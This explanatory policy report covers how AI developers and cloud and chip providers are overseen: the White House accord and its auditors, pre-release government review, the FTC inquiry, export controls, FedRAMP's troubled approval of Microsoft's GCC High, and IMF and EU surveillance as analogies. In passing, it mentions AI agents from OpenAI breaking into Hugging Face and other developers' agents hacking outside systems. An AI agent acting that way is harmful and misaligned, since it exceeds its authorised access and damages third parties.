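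No later signatories are known. When the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December, the White House named only the original six, with SpaceX in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and will aim to have its board committee meet. None of the companies had announced an auditor by the time of the 3 December meeting, so neither Google nor Nvidia had yet shown that an outsider would test its controls.

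Nvidia is an odd signatory because the accord is about companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Nvidia claims in its own framework that it isn't developing any. The December deadlines apply to Nvidia as they do to the other signatories, so it will presumably have to hire an auditor. In a narrow audit, the auditor could accept Nvidia's definition and find little to examine. A more useful audit would cover the models Nvidia releases, whatever Nvidia calls them.

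Under the accord, the auditor checks the controls on a company's models. The accord does not mention the security of servers that Google rents to Anthropic, or how Nvidia decides which customers to supply or finance. Crowell & Moring notes that far more companies deploy frontier models than train them, and that it "remains to be seen" whether the deployers will adopt the accord. A broad reading of "deploying" would include Amazon when it sells Claude through Bedrock, but not when it rents Anthropic the machines to train Claude.

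The accord's signatories, which buy from and compete with one another, have also promised to meet regularly and agree on standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. Nvidia will discuss safety standards with some of its largest customers, which have reason not to offend it because it allocates scarce chips.

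Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would turn many of the accord's principles into law, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm describes the bill's main elements as internal risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation. All three could apply to a cloud company, depending again on how the bill defines the regulated party.

### Government review before release

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 called for a separate, voluntary system in which the government can use the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. The details are secret and many of the standards are classified, according to CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies ahead of first*. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that models qualify based on a classified test of their ability to attack and defend computer systems. The order rules out using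 the system as a basis for compulsory licences or approvals.

On 4 August officials met the companies to discuss the completed framework. Nvidia and Microsoft reportedly attended, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The reviews will apply only to closed models, whose developers keep control of them, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, which cites Axios. As a model developer, Nvidia is best known for open models, so the process as it stands exempts most of the models it releases.

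The likely reason for the exemption is competition with China, whose developers release many open models. The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds. If someone finds a dangerous ability after release, a developer can withdraw a closed model, but copies of an open one stay in circulation, so a review before release matters more for open models. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so an open Nvidia model above that threshold could face the EU's stricter duties and no American review.

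Microsoft, Google and Amazon could all have closed models that qualify, but outsiders can't tell which ones do because the test is classified. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that the United States still lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models. He added that a voluntary system that covers only closed models places the uncertainty on a handful of companies.

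The order gives the government and selected "trusted partners" early access to models. The partners' identities are not public. If they include cloud companies, those companies would gain another role in checking other companies' models, and Amazon or Microsoft might see a competitor's model weeks before that competitor's customers do.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC's study of cloud partnerships, which began in 2024, dealt with competition. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes it from the investigation the agency confirmed on 30 September 2026, which concerns the risks that AI poses to consumers. The FTC confirmed that this investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which it did not name. In October it issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and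 OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

There are no public reports of a company being investigated for supplying chips or computing. Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia could be among the unnamed companies, but probably as AI developers. The FTC can also demand records from companies it isn't investigating. For example, a cloud company might have to hand over its logs of a break-in by a customer's AI agents without having to explain its own security.

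The inquiry also covers the evaluator METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The FTC can include METR because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies to most companies, whether or not they train AI models.

The FTC's authority over deceptive statements could make it more useful for overseeing infrastructure providers than any of the AI laws. If a cloud company falsely told customers that its own engineers could not reach their model weights, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. It could do the same with a broken promise in a frontier safety framework. However, this approach tends to work after something has gone wrong. It also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a company that makes no claims about security is harder to accuse of deception.

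The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that met the accord's signatories in December. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its report is due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced the force on 4 October. Its charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches and hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

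Clayton has described the aim more broadly. He wants the government to require "frontier labs and other participants" to deal with any harms, as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If "other participants" included data-centre operators, a cloud company would have to report a theft of weights itself, and the government would no longer depend on the developer to discover and report it. Clayton's examples, though, involve developers whose AI agents broke into other people's systems.

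### Reporting clusters and identifying cloud customers

President Biden's 2023 executive order came closer to regulating infrastructure itself. It required developers to report very large training runs, and it also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cloud company with such a cluster would have had to report it even if the company never trained a model.

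The order applied this duty to machines in a single data centre, linked by a fast network, with a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that means 100,000 chips. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example reach only half that level, so their owner would not have had to report them to the government, even though they could complete in 60 days a training run that the developer had to report.

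In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to collect these reports every quarter. It had not finished the rules when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reports would have helped officials locate the largest clusters but contained little about security. The order's questions about protecting model weights went to developers, as the AI Act's do.

Commerce's other proposal, for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, would have put cloud companies under more scrutiny. Each company would have needed a written programme for verifying foreign customers and the people who ultimately own them, and would have had to make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. The company would have had to certify the programme to Commerce every year, and Commerce could have assessed whether it was complying.

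The proposal would have let Commerce excuse a company from the identity checks if the company ran a good enough programme for detecting and stopping abuse. Officials would then have had to judge how well a cloud company polices its own service, which no American regulator now does routinely. They would have looked mostly at hacking, though the proposal also required reports when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

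The proposal rested on two executive orders. The requirement to report foreign training runs came from Biden's order and lost its legal basis when Trump revoked it. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021 over concern that foreign hackers were renting American servers. Revoking Biden's order did not cancel the earlier one, so Commerce could still finalize the identity-check requirement without a new law, though it is not known to have done so.

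### Export controls

Chip export rules are the strictest rules on any company in this market. They apply directly to the seller, and a seller that deliberately breaks them can face criminal prosecution, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. By comparison, SB 53's maximum is a civil penalty of $1 million per violation.

The rules score each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

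989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for sale to China. The Commerce Department used to refuse these licences by default. In January 2026 it began to consider applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory speed is within a set limit. Nvidia's H200, which has the same score as the H100 but more and faster memory, is within both limits. The newer B200 does not qualify because it scores around 36,000.

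The January rule does not require chip buyers to test the models they train, though its conditions resemble safety regulation. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips to confirm how fast they are, the buyer needs adequate security procedures to keep them from unauthorized users, and the seller has to keep shipments to China below half of its domestic sales.

Export law restricts cloud companies less tightly, because it was written for goods that cross a border. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre doesn't necessarily export anything. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that a cloud company could need a licence if it knew a customer in China was training a model for weapons or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export law to remote access to chips more generally.

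The most direct American attempt to regulate the security of AI data centres was also an export rule. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced chips could go to most countries. Large cloud companies could have avoided the country-by-country limits by becoming approved operators. To qualify, they would have had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting at their data centres, and keep most of their AI computing in the United States and close allies.

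The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, so a company storing them abroad would have had to meet a set security standard. This duty usually falls only on the developer, but the rule would have extended it to the data centre operator. Nvidia campaigned against the rule, arguing that it would push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

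## How government dependence on a provider weakens inspection

One set of American security rules does apply directly to cloud companies. To sell cloud services to federal agencies, a company normally needs approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the Obama administration created in 2011. FedRAMP does not assess AI safety, but its reviewers ask many of the questions Anthropic might have about the servers that hold its model weights, such as how the cloud company protects data and how quickly it repairs flaws. Microsoft failed to satisfy those reviewers for almost five years, but they approved its cloud service anyway, largely because so many agencies already used it.

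### What the reviewers could not see

The service was Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Office 365 programs for highly sensitive government information. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported on the review in March 2026, using internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

An agency could review a cloud service against FedRAMP's standards itself and start using it before FedRAMP had finished its own review. The Justice Department did this with GCC High in early 2020. Its decision put GCC High on FedRAMP's public list as "in process", which was good advertising for the service, and FedRAMP began its review that April.

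FedRAMP requires companies to encrypt data as it travels between servers. To check this, the reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams of the data's path through each part of GCC High. Microsoft said that was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with the email program, Exchange Online. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where it encrypted and decrypted the data. The reviewers supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams never had enough detail. One former reviewer said the team "never got past Exchange".

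John Bergin, who handled the review for Microsoft, called it a "rock fetching exercise" and said something was always missing because FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings. His complaint became weaker once FedRAMP supplied a template, and the reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail. Microsoft may also have been unable to comply. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said Microsoft's engineers struggled to map systems based on decades-old code. Microsoft says it runs one of the broadest platforms in the world and that separating and securing its older systems is continuous work.

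FedRAMP also relies on outside assessors, whom the cloud company hires and pays. Microsoft hired Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former reviewer, both firms privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged such confidential warnings because it knew assessors might not want to criticise a paying client in an official report.

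Kratos still recommended GCC High. It denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder and put Kratos on a corrective plan, under which it could have lost its accreditation. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, sees no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. If the former reviewer is right, the payments affected what the assessors wrote more than what they noticed. The external auditors in the White House accord could face the same pressure, since companies can choose and pay them too.

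### Why FedRAMP approved the service

In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Chinese hackers had broken into a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud a few months earlier. Conrad's staff had held 18 detailed technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review. That is about twelve weeks' work for one person, spread over three and a half years, so waiting probably accounted for much of the delay.

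Microsoft turned to the Justice Department for support. An official there said that Bergin urged the department to "throw around our weight". At a meeting in December, Melinda Rogers, who had approved GCC High in 2020 and was now the department's chief information officer, sided with Microsoft against FedRAMP. Her department could not easily leave the service, and she risked being blamed if hackers got into a system that FedRAMP had refused to approve. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of an assessor it had accredited. He had a point about FedRAMP's responsibility for its assessors, but FedRAMP still didn't have the information.

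By then other agencies had adopted GCC High. Defence contractors had too, because the Pentagon requires them to use cloud services that meet FedRAMP's standards. In the summer of 2024 a new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. The team got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for and repaired vulnerabilities. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

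According to the same summary, refusing approval would affect several agencies already using GCC High, and approval with continued oversight was "better value". FedRAMP authorised the service on 26 December 2024, with a cover report warning agencies of its deficiencies and unknown risks.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", had never received the second team's assessment, and had met the conditions of the approval. The GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. In a 2024 memo, the White House had called for more, including the ability to validate cloud companies' security claims. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a $10 million annual budget, its lowest in a decade, which limits how closely it can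 check whether Microsoft keeps to the conditions.

None of this proves that GCC High is insecure, since a poorly documented system can still be safe. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain government cloud systems, which Justice Department officials had not learned from the review. The department's rules barred non-citizens from such work without a waiver, and the security plan Microsoft had given it for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials before 2020, and it has since ended the practice. It had a similar arrangement at the Pentagon. *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called it "designed to comply with contracting rules" but said it had exposed his department to unacceptable risk.

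Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. It also hired Lisa Monaco, who as deputy attorney general had launched a programme to pursue contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. Microsoft says Rogers's hiring had no connection with the review, that both appointments followed ethics rules, and that Monaco does not work on federal contracts. An official who hopes to work for a company later has another reason to avoid confronting it, though these appointments don't prove that either official favoured Microsoft while in government.

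### What it costs to refuse

The reviewers' choice can be put as a simple model. The numbers are invented as an illustration and are not estimates for GCC High. An inspector refuses approval when the expected loss from a flaw is greater than the cost of withdrawing the service:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the flaw leads to a serious breach, L is the loss from that breach, and C is the cost of moving everyone off the service. If p is 5% and L is $10 billion, the expected loss is $500 million. Suppose 20 agencies will eventually use the service and moving each one to a replacement costs $100 million.

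| Agencies already using the service | Cost of withdrawal | Expected loss | Chance of a breach above which refusal makes sense | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $500 million | 1% | Refuse |
| 5 | $500 million | $500 million | 5% | Evenly balanced |
| 20 | $2 billion | $500 million | 20% | Approve |

The flaw is equally dangerous in every row because the expected loss covers the use that all 20 agencies would eventually make of the service. By the last row, however, withdrawing the service would be too disruptive for the inspector to act on the flaw. If the inspector finishes before any agency has adopted the service, there is nothing to withdraw, and a refusal only delays the agencies while they find another product.

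The inspector doesn't know the chance of a breach, p, and after wide adoption this uncertainty helps the company. When one agency uses the product, the inspector can refuse on a reasonable suspicion that p is above 1%. When 20 agencies use it, the inspector has to believe that p is above 20%, and most of the documents that could show this belong to the company. A FedRAMP reviewer told Justice Department officials that the team could not "even quantify the unknowns".

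Wide adoption also weakens the company's reason to fix the flaw. Suppose the repair costs $300 million. If the company expects the inspector to refuse approval, it will pay for the repair to keep a contract worth more than that. If it knows the inspector can't refuse, it can keep the contract without paying, so it has little reason to fix the flaw unless it fears for its reputation or expects customers to sue.

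The model's main omission is what the agencies would use instead. If their old systems had a 4% chance of an equally large breach, refusal would reduce the expected loss by only $100 million and would barely be worthwhile even with a single user. The Justice Department made a version of this argument, since it considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centres.

An inspector can also impose conditions or limit a service's use instead of approving or refusing it outright. Conditions that cut the chance of a breach from 5% to 2% would reduce expected losses by $300 million without moving any users, provided someone checks that the company meets them. Limiting the service to one or two agencies until the review ends would keep the cost of withdrawal low. FedRAMP set conditions on GCC High only after the service had spread.

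An inspector of AI data centres would have a similar problem. Few companies besides Amazon, Microsoft and Google could take over a large developer's work at short notice, so closing a building that runs Claude would disrupt Anthropic's customers. Inspecting the building before Anthropic moved in would be much less disruptive, because a bad result would only delay the opening.

Federal agencies are adopting AI through the cloud. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares technology companies' current AI offers to the government with the "free" security upgrades they gave the Biden administration, and warns that such offers are not really free. A free trial can bring in many users before anyone finishes an inspection.

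FedRAMP is trying to approve services faster. The AI company Perplexity was the first to be certified under the full version of the faster process at the level closest to the old "moderate" one, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). A faster review helps if it ends before agencies depend on the product, but not if FedRAMP saves time by examining less.

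### The Cyber Safety Review Board

A body that investigates failures but doesn't approve products can criticise a company without having to replace its service. President Biden created such a body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, by executive order in 2021 to examine major cyber incidents. Its members came from government and the private sector, and its last completed review covered the 2023 break-in that led the White House to question FedRAMP.

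In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had stolen a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the digital passes users receive when they log in. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's system let it work on business accounts too. The hackers could therefore give themselves access to almost any Exchange Online mailbox, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

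The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". In 2021, after a large outage, Microsoft stopped manually replacing the keys it used to sign login tokens, without having an automatic system ready. As a result, a key due for retirement in March 2021 still worked in 2023. Google, Amazon and Oracle had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, recorded many of the tokens it issued, so it could reject one it had never issued.

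The State Department discovered the break-in before Microsoft did. It found evidence of Microsoft's security failure in a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra for a premium licence. The board wanted cloud companies to supply such logs free of charge.

FedRAMP had approved the government service that the hackers broke into. The board found that federal requirements did not consistently include sound handling of signing keys, so a company could meet them and still handle its keys poorly.

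According to the board, Microsoft cooperated fully but was slow to correct a mistake. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when one of its systems crashed. It then found that it had no such file containing the key. Microsoft told the board early in the review that the errors in its announcement were "not material", and acknowledged in November that the account was inaccurate. It corrected the announcement only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Until then, customers could reasonably have believed that Microsoft knew how the key had leaked and had fixed the problem.

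Microsoft began a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Joyce, a member of the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security. A Microsoft executive took responsibility at a congressional hearing and promised to address the weaknesses, according to ProPublica's *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat*. FedRAMP's second team still found basic problems in GCC High later in 2024.

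The board and ProPublica's investigation are not entirely independent sources on Microsoft. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist and former member of the board, called the GCC High approval "security theater" in ProPublica's article. However, the board drew its findings from Microsoft's briefings and 19 other organisations, while ProPublica relied mainly on FedRAMP's records and staff.

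The board recommended that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, check each year which security practices the government's main cloud suppliers follow and publish the results, including any refusal to provide information. This would put pressure on suppliers without requiring anyone to stop using their services. If CISA had done this for GCC High from 2020, Microsoft's missing diagrams might have become public while many agencies could still choose another product.

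The board had little protection. It could not compel companies to give evidence, and only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it an incident. On 20 January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of every Department of Homeland Security advisory committee, including the board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes an official memo citing "eliminating the misuse of resources" as a reason. The dismissals ended the board's unfinished review of Chinese break-ins at American telecoms companies. Because the dismissals applied to every committee, they are not evidence that Microsoft or any other company had the board removed.

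The administration kept the executive order that created the board, as Lawfare notes, and dismissed members could reapply. But *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the seats were still empty in late November 2026. In 2025, Representative Andrew Garbarino asked for a review of the board's structure before anyone revived it, because it had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. When Microsoft's email service failed around the world in November 2026, Microsoft wrote its own account of the cause. Even with members, the board might not have investigated, since it had never examined an accidental outage.

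Two bills would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey's bill would set up a five-member board with the power to demand evidence and a mandate to examine breakdowns in regulatory oversight as well as cyberattacks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. That mandate might allow the board to investigate an approval like GCC High's. The bipartisan ROOT CAUSE Act would place an investigations board inside CISA. Hanson notes that sponsors would have to reintroduce both bills if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

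### Evaluators and the companies that support them

AI evaluators also depend on companies they may have to criticise, as the IMF depends on its most powerful member states. Evaluators need access to unreleased models and a lot of computing power, and AI developers and cloud companies provide much of both.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The claim is credible because Saurous was describing a weakness in METR's own line of work. The remark was about AI developers, but these include the cloud companies Google and Amazon, with which METR has piloted risk assessments.

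METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to models and computing credits. The policy removes the most direct pressure, but METR still needs the companies to give it access. METR published its own report on the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, which is some evidence that it will report embarrassing facts about a company that supports it. But OpenAI had let METR investigate, and a company that expected worse findings could have refused.

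Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so it does not have to sell its services to the companies it tests, but it still needs developers' consent to test models before release. The institute has priority access to public computing, including Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia can't switch off chips it has already sold, though the government may want to buy more.

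The institute relies more directly on a cloud company for some of the outside research it supports. In July 2025 it launched a fund for work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Amazon Web Services joined as a partner and offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. American academics receive similar help. When the National Science Foundation began a pilot programme in January 2024 to give researchers access to AI computing, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Researchers apply through the foundation, which puts some distance between them and the donors. But they can spend a company's credits only on that company's service, and they may have to rework their software if they later switch providers.

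These arrangements give evaluators and researchers a reason to be careful about criticising a supplier, but they don't show that anyone has softened a result. Someone could test for that by comparing evaluators with and without a company's support on the same model, or by looking for findings that changed after a company complained. The account of Coalfire and Kratos is closer to evidence of bias than Saurous's remark, because it describes assessors who privately raised doubts about a service that Kratos then recommended. But the account comes from one former reviewer, and Kratos disputes it.

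A panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed in November 2026 that the state license AI auditors and revoke the licences of those that are not independent enough. It also asked the state to consider choosing the auditor for each evaluation, so that auditors could write harsh reports without fear of losing the next contract. Under either measure, an auditor who runs tests on computing credits from the company under review would still depend on that company. The panel also proposed funding CalCompute, a public cloud, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This could reduce that dependence if the state bought enough capacity and let auditors use it.

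## IMF and EU economic surveillance as models

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews the economies of all 191 of its member countries, including the rich ones that provide most of its money and hold most of the votes. AI evaluators that depend on cloud companies are in much the same position. The European Union (EU) reviews its members' budgets and, unlike the IMF, can fine some of them for overspending. Both institutions have dealt with powerful members for decades and have been lenient with them at important moments.

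### How an Article IV consultation works

The Fund's regular country review is an Article IV consultation, named after the part of its founding treaty that requires it. The IMF's *Guidance Note for Surveillance Under Article IV Consultations* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. Every member has a legal duty to consult the Fund and supply the data it needs. The standard interval is 12 months. Some countries can wait up to 24 months if they agree, but not those that matter to the world economy.
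2. Before a visit, the Fund's economists request figures and write an internal note on the advice they intend to give. Other departments comment on the note, and senior management approves it.
3. The economists meet officials, companies and civic groups, and discuss their main findings with the government before they leave.
4. They then write a staff report with forecasts, risks, advice and the government's replies. They grade the country's data from A (adequate) to D (serious shortcomings) and record how the government responded to earlier advice.
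5. The Executive Board, whose 25 directors represent the member countries, discusses the report. This normally happens within 65 days of the end of the talks, or 90 days for poorer countries.
6. The Fund publishes the report if the government consents, which it is expected to do.

IMF economists may not negotiate their report with the government or show it a draft, though they should already have raised every point in person. The government has a right of reply and can ask the Fund to delete market-sensitive passages.

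The Fund can do little to a country that won't take part in its reviews. If a review is more than a year overdue, the managing director can write to the government, and the Fund publishes a list of countries whose reviews are more than 18 months late.

IMF members must consult with the Fund and must not manipulate their exchange rates. On domestic economic policy, they only have to make their best efforts, and the Fund has to give them the benefit of any reasonable doubt. A government doesn't have to change a policy that damages other economies if it keeps its own economy stable.

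Countries that borrow from the Fund usually receive the money in stages and must meet agreed conditions, such as a limit on the budget deficit, to get the next payment. *Enhancing Clarity of Key Elements in the Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (Jannils and Wojnilower, 2024) notes that the Fund may set a condition only if it is critical to the loan programme or its monitoring, or necessary under the Fund's own rules. Germany and the United States go through the same kind of annual review as a borrower, but the Fund has no payment to withhold from them.

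For most members, the review works by persuasion. The Fund defines traction as the relevance and added value of its advice, and says traction depends on how constructively a government discusses the advice and how much the advice influences policy. According to Jannils and Wojnilower, traction also depends on whether governments believe the Fund treats them all alike. A Fund study found that traction tended to be weak in advanced economies on monetary policy, trade and exchange rates, possibly because those countries have many experts of their own.

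### What the American veto covers

A country's votes at the Fund depend mainly on its financial contribution. The United States has the largest share, 16.49%, according to the Congressional Research Service. Major policy decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone, and it would keep that veto unless its share fell to 15% or less.

The veto applies to some of the decisions on an IMF list of special majorities, but not to others.

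| Decision | Votes needed | Can the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the founding treaty | 85%, and three-fifths of the members | Yes |
| Expel a member | 85%, and a majority of the members | Yes |
| Suspend a member's voting rights | 70% | No |
| Approve a loan | 50% | No |

The United States has let its voting share shrink over the years to make room for new members, but has taken care to keep its veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). China produced 17.7% of the world's GDP in 2024 and has the largest gap of any member between its shares of GDP and votes.

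A high threshold also makes it harder for the United States to pass its own proposals, because smaller groups of other countries can block them. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research that found US voting power to be much greater than its share of votes, but to fall steeply as the required majority rises.

If the Fund is lenient towards the United States, the reason is more likely to be informal influence than the American veto, because no country can use its votes to remove a sentence from a staff report. An American customarily serves as first deputy managing director, and the Congressional Research Service cites several studies suggesting that American allies get more favourable programmes from international lenders. These studies are about lending, so they are only indirect evidence about the reviews.

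### The warnings the Fund did not give

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011) reviewed the Fund's performance between 2004 and 2007, just before the global financial crisis, and found that it had given few clear warnings. In their reviews of the United States and Britain, the Fund's economists had largely endorsed the financial practices that later failed. After the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, the Fund had started an exercise to identify countries at risk of a crisis, but it left out the advanced economies, even though some Board members wanted them included.

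The IMF Independent Evaluation Office put much of the blame for the failure on the thinking of the Fund's economists. Most of them shared the view of American and British officials that markets would discipline banks and that a crisis was unlikely in a rich country. They were also uncomfortable challenging central banks that had better data and many highly qualified economists. The teams reviewing advanced economies typically got the data they asked for, and the Fund ignored or misread much of what it had, so missing data was not a core reason for the failure.

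Staff also had reasons to keep quiet. Several senior economists thought expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career". Many believed they could criticise the largest shareholders only to a limited extent, and one explained that "you're owned by these governments". Staff expected management to side with a government in a dispute, and they knew of a few cases where governments had asked the Fund to replace members of a review team.

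Staff and management reported no overt American pressure to change the Fund's messages, but some other large advanced economies did press staff to tone down criticism. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that political constraints, except possibly self-censorship, were not a major cause of the failure, though it acknowledged that ranking the causes involved subjective judgement.

Most outside economists also missed the crisis, including many who owed nothing to the American government, so the evaluation is weaker evidence of capture by powerful members than the quotations suggest. But capture and groupthink are hard to separate, since an economist who fears for his career has less reason to question what everyone around him believes.

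Other governments noticed the difference in treatment. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported that, in an earlier survey, 86% of respondents from large emerging economies said the Fund's reviews served the interests of its largest shareholders. Officials also said the Fund sometimes delivered sensitive warnings privately and orally. Some admitted they could not remember what the Fund had told them, because the only written record was the official concluding statement.

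### The late examination of American finance

In 1999 the Fund and the World Bank began offering detailed assessments of countries' financial systems. Participation was voluntary, and more than 120 countries took part before the United States did, according to *After the Supernova*. The trade site DerivSource reported that the United States agreed to an assessment in 2006. But the Fund's team did not make its first visit until October 2009, more than a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The team held over 150 meetings and finished its report, the IMF's *United States Financial System Stability Assessment*, in July 2010.

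An earlier assessment might not have prevented much. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported that some officials and staff thought the stress tests used in these assessments could have made countries complacent, because the Fund did not explain the tests' limits. Even so, the country with the world's most important financial system had been able to put off its assessment for a decade.

In September 2010 the IMF's Board made financial sector assessments compulsory every five years for countries with systemically important financial sectors. The IMF (2010) chose 25 countries, including the United States, based on the size of their financial sectors and their connections with those of other countries. The assessment team must now also judge how well a country's own regulators supervise its banks and other financial firms.

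### The debate over traction in 2026

The Fund is reviewing its surveillance again in 2026, with traction as one of the three main objectives. Mühleisen (2026), in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*, finds plenty of blunt advice in the latest reports. The Fund's economists estimated that China's currency was potentially undervalued by 12 to 21%. They also projected that US government debt would reach 140% of GDP by 2031 and described the country's fiscal course as "a growing global stability risk".

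Mühleisen, a former Fund official, complains that these findings were missing from the managing director's main speech at the spring meetings and from the Fund's report on the world economy, which get far more attention. He wants the Fund to quote its country reviews in both, and to survey its staff regularly on whether managers have weakened their conclusions.

The 2026 reports are some evidence that the Fund has become more willing to criticise its largest members since 2007. It is much harder to show that those members act on its advice. Mühleisen points to the growing fragmentation of world trade as a sign that large members ignore good advice, but governments raise tariffs for many reasons, and some would have done so whatever the Fund wrote.

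### France and Germany before the EU Council

The EU's rules are stricter on paper. Member countries agreed to limit their budget deficits to 3% of GDP. When a country exceeds the limit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a series of steps called the excessive deficit procedure. The Council, in this case the members' finance ministers, votes on each step. For countries that use the euro, the last step is a fine.

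France and Germany both exceeded the limit in 2002. By November 2003 the Commission had concluded that neither was doing enough, and it asked the Council to move both to the final stage before sanctions.

Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. Only euro countries voted on the final stage, and larger countries had more votes. In Germany's case the other euro countries had 60 votes, and the Commission needed two-thirds of these, or 40, so any group with 21 votes could block it. France and Italy had ten each, so they needed only one more country. Ministers who expected their own countries to break the limit also had a reason to be lenient, since they might soon want the same treatment.

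On 25 November 2003 the Commission failed to get its majority. The ministers instead adopted their own conclusions, which suspended both procedures in return for promises from France and Germany to bring their deficits under 3% by 2005.

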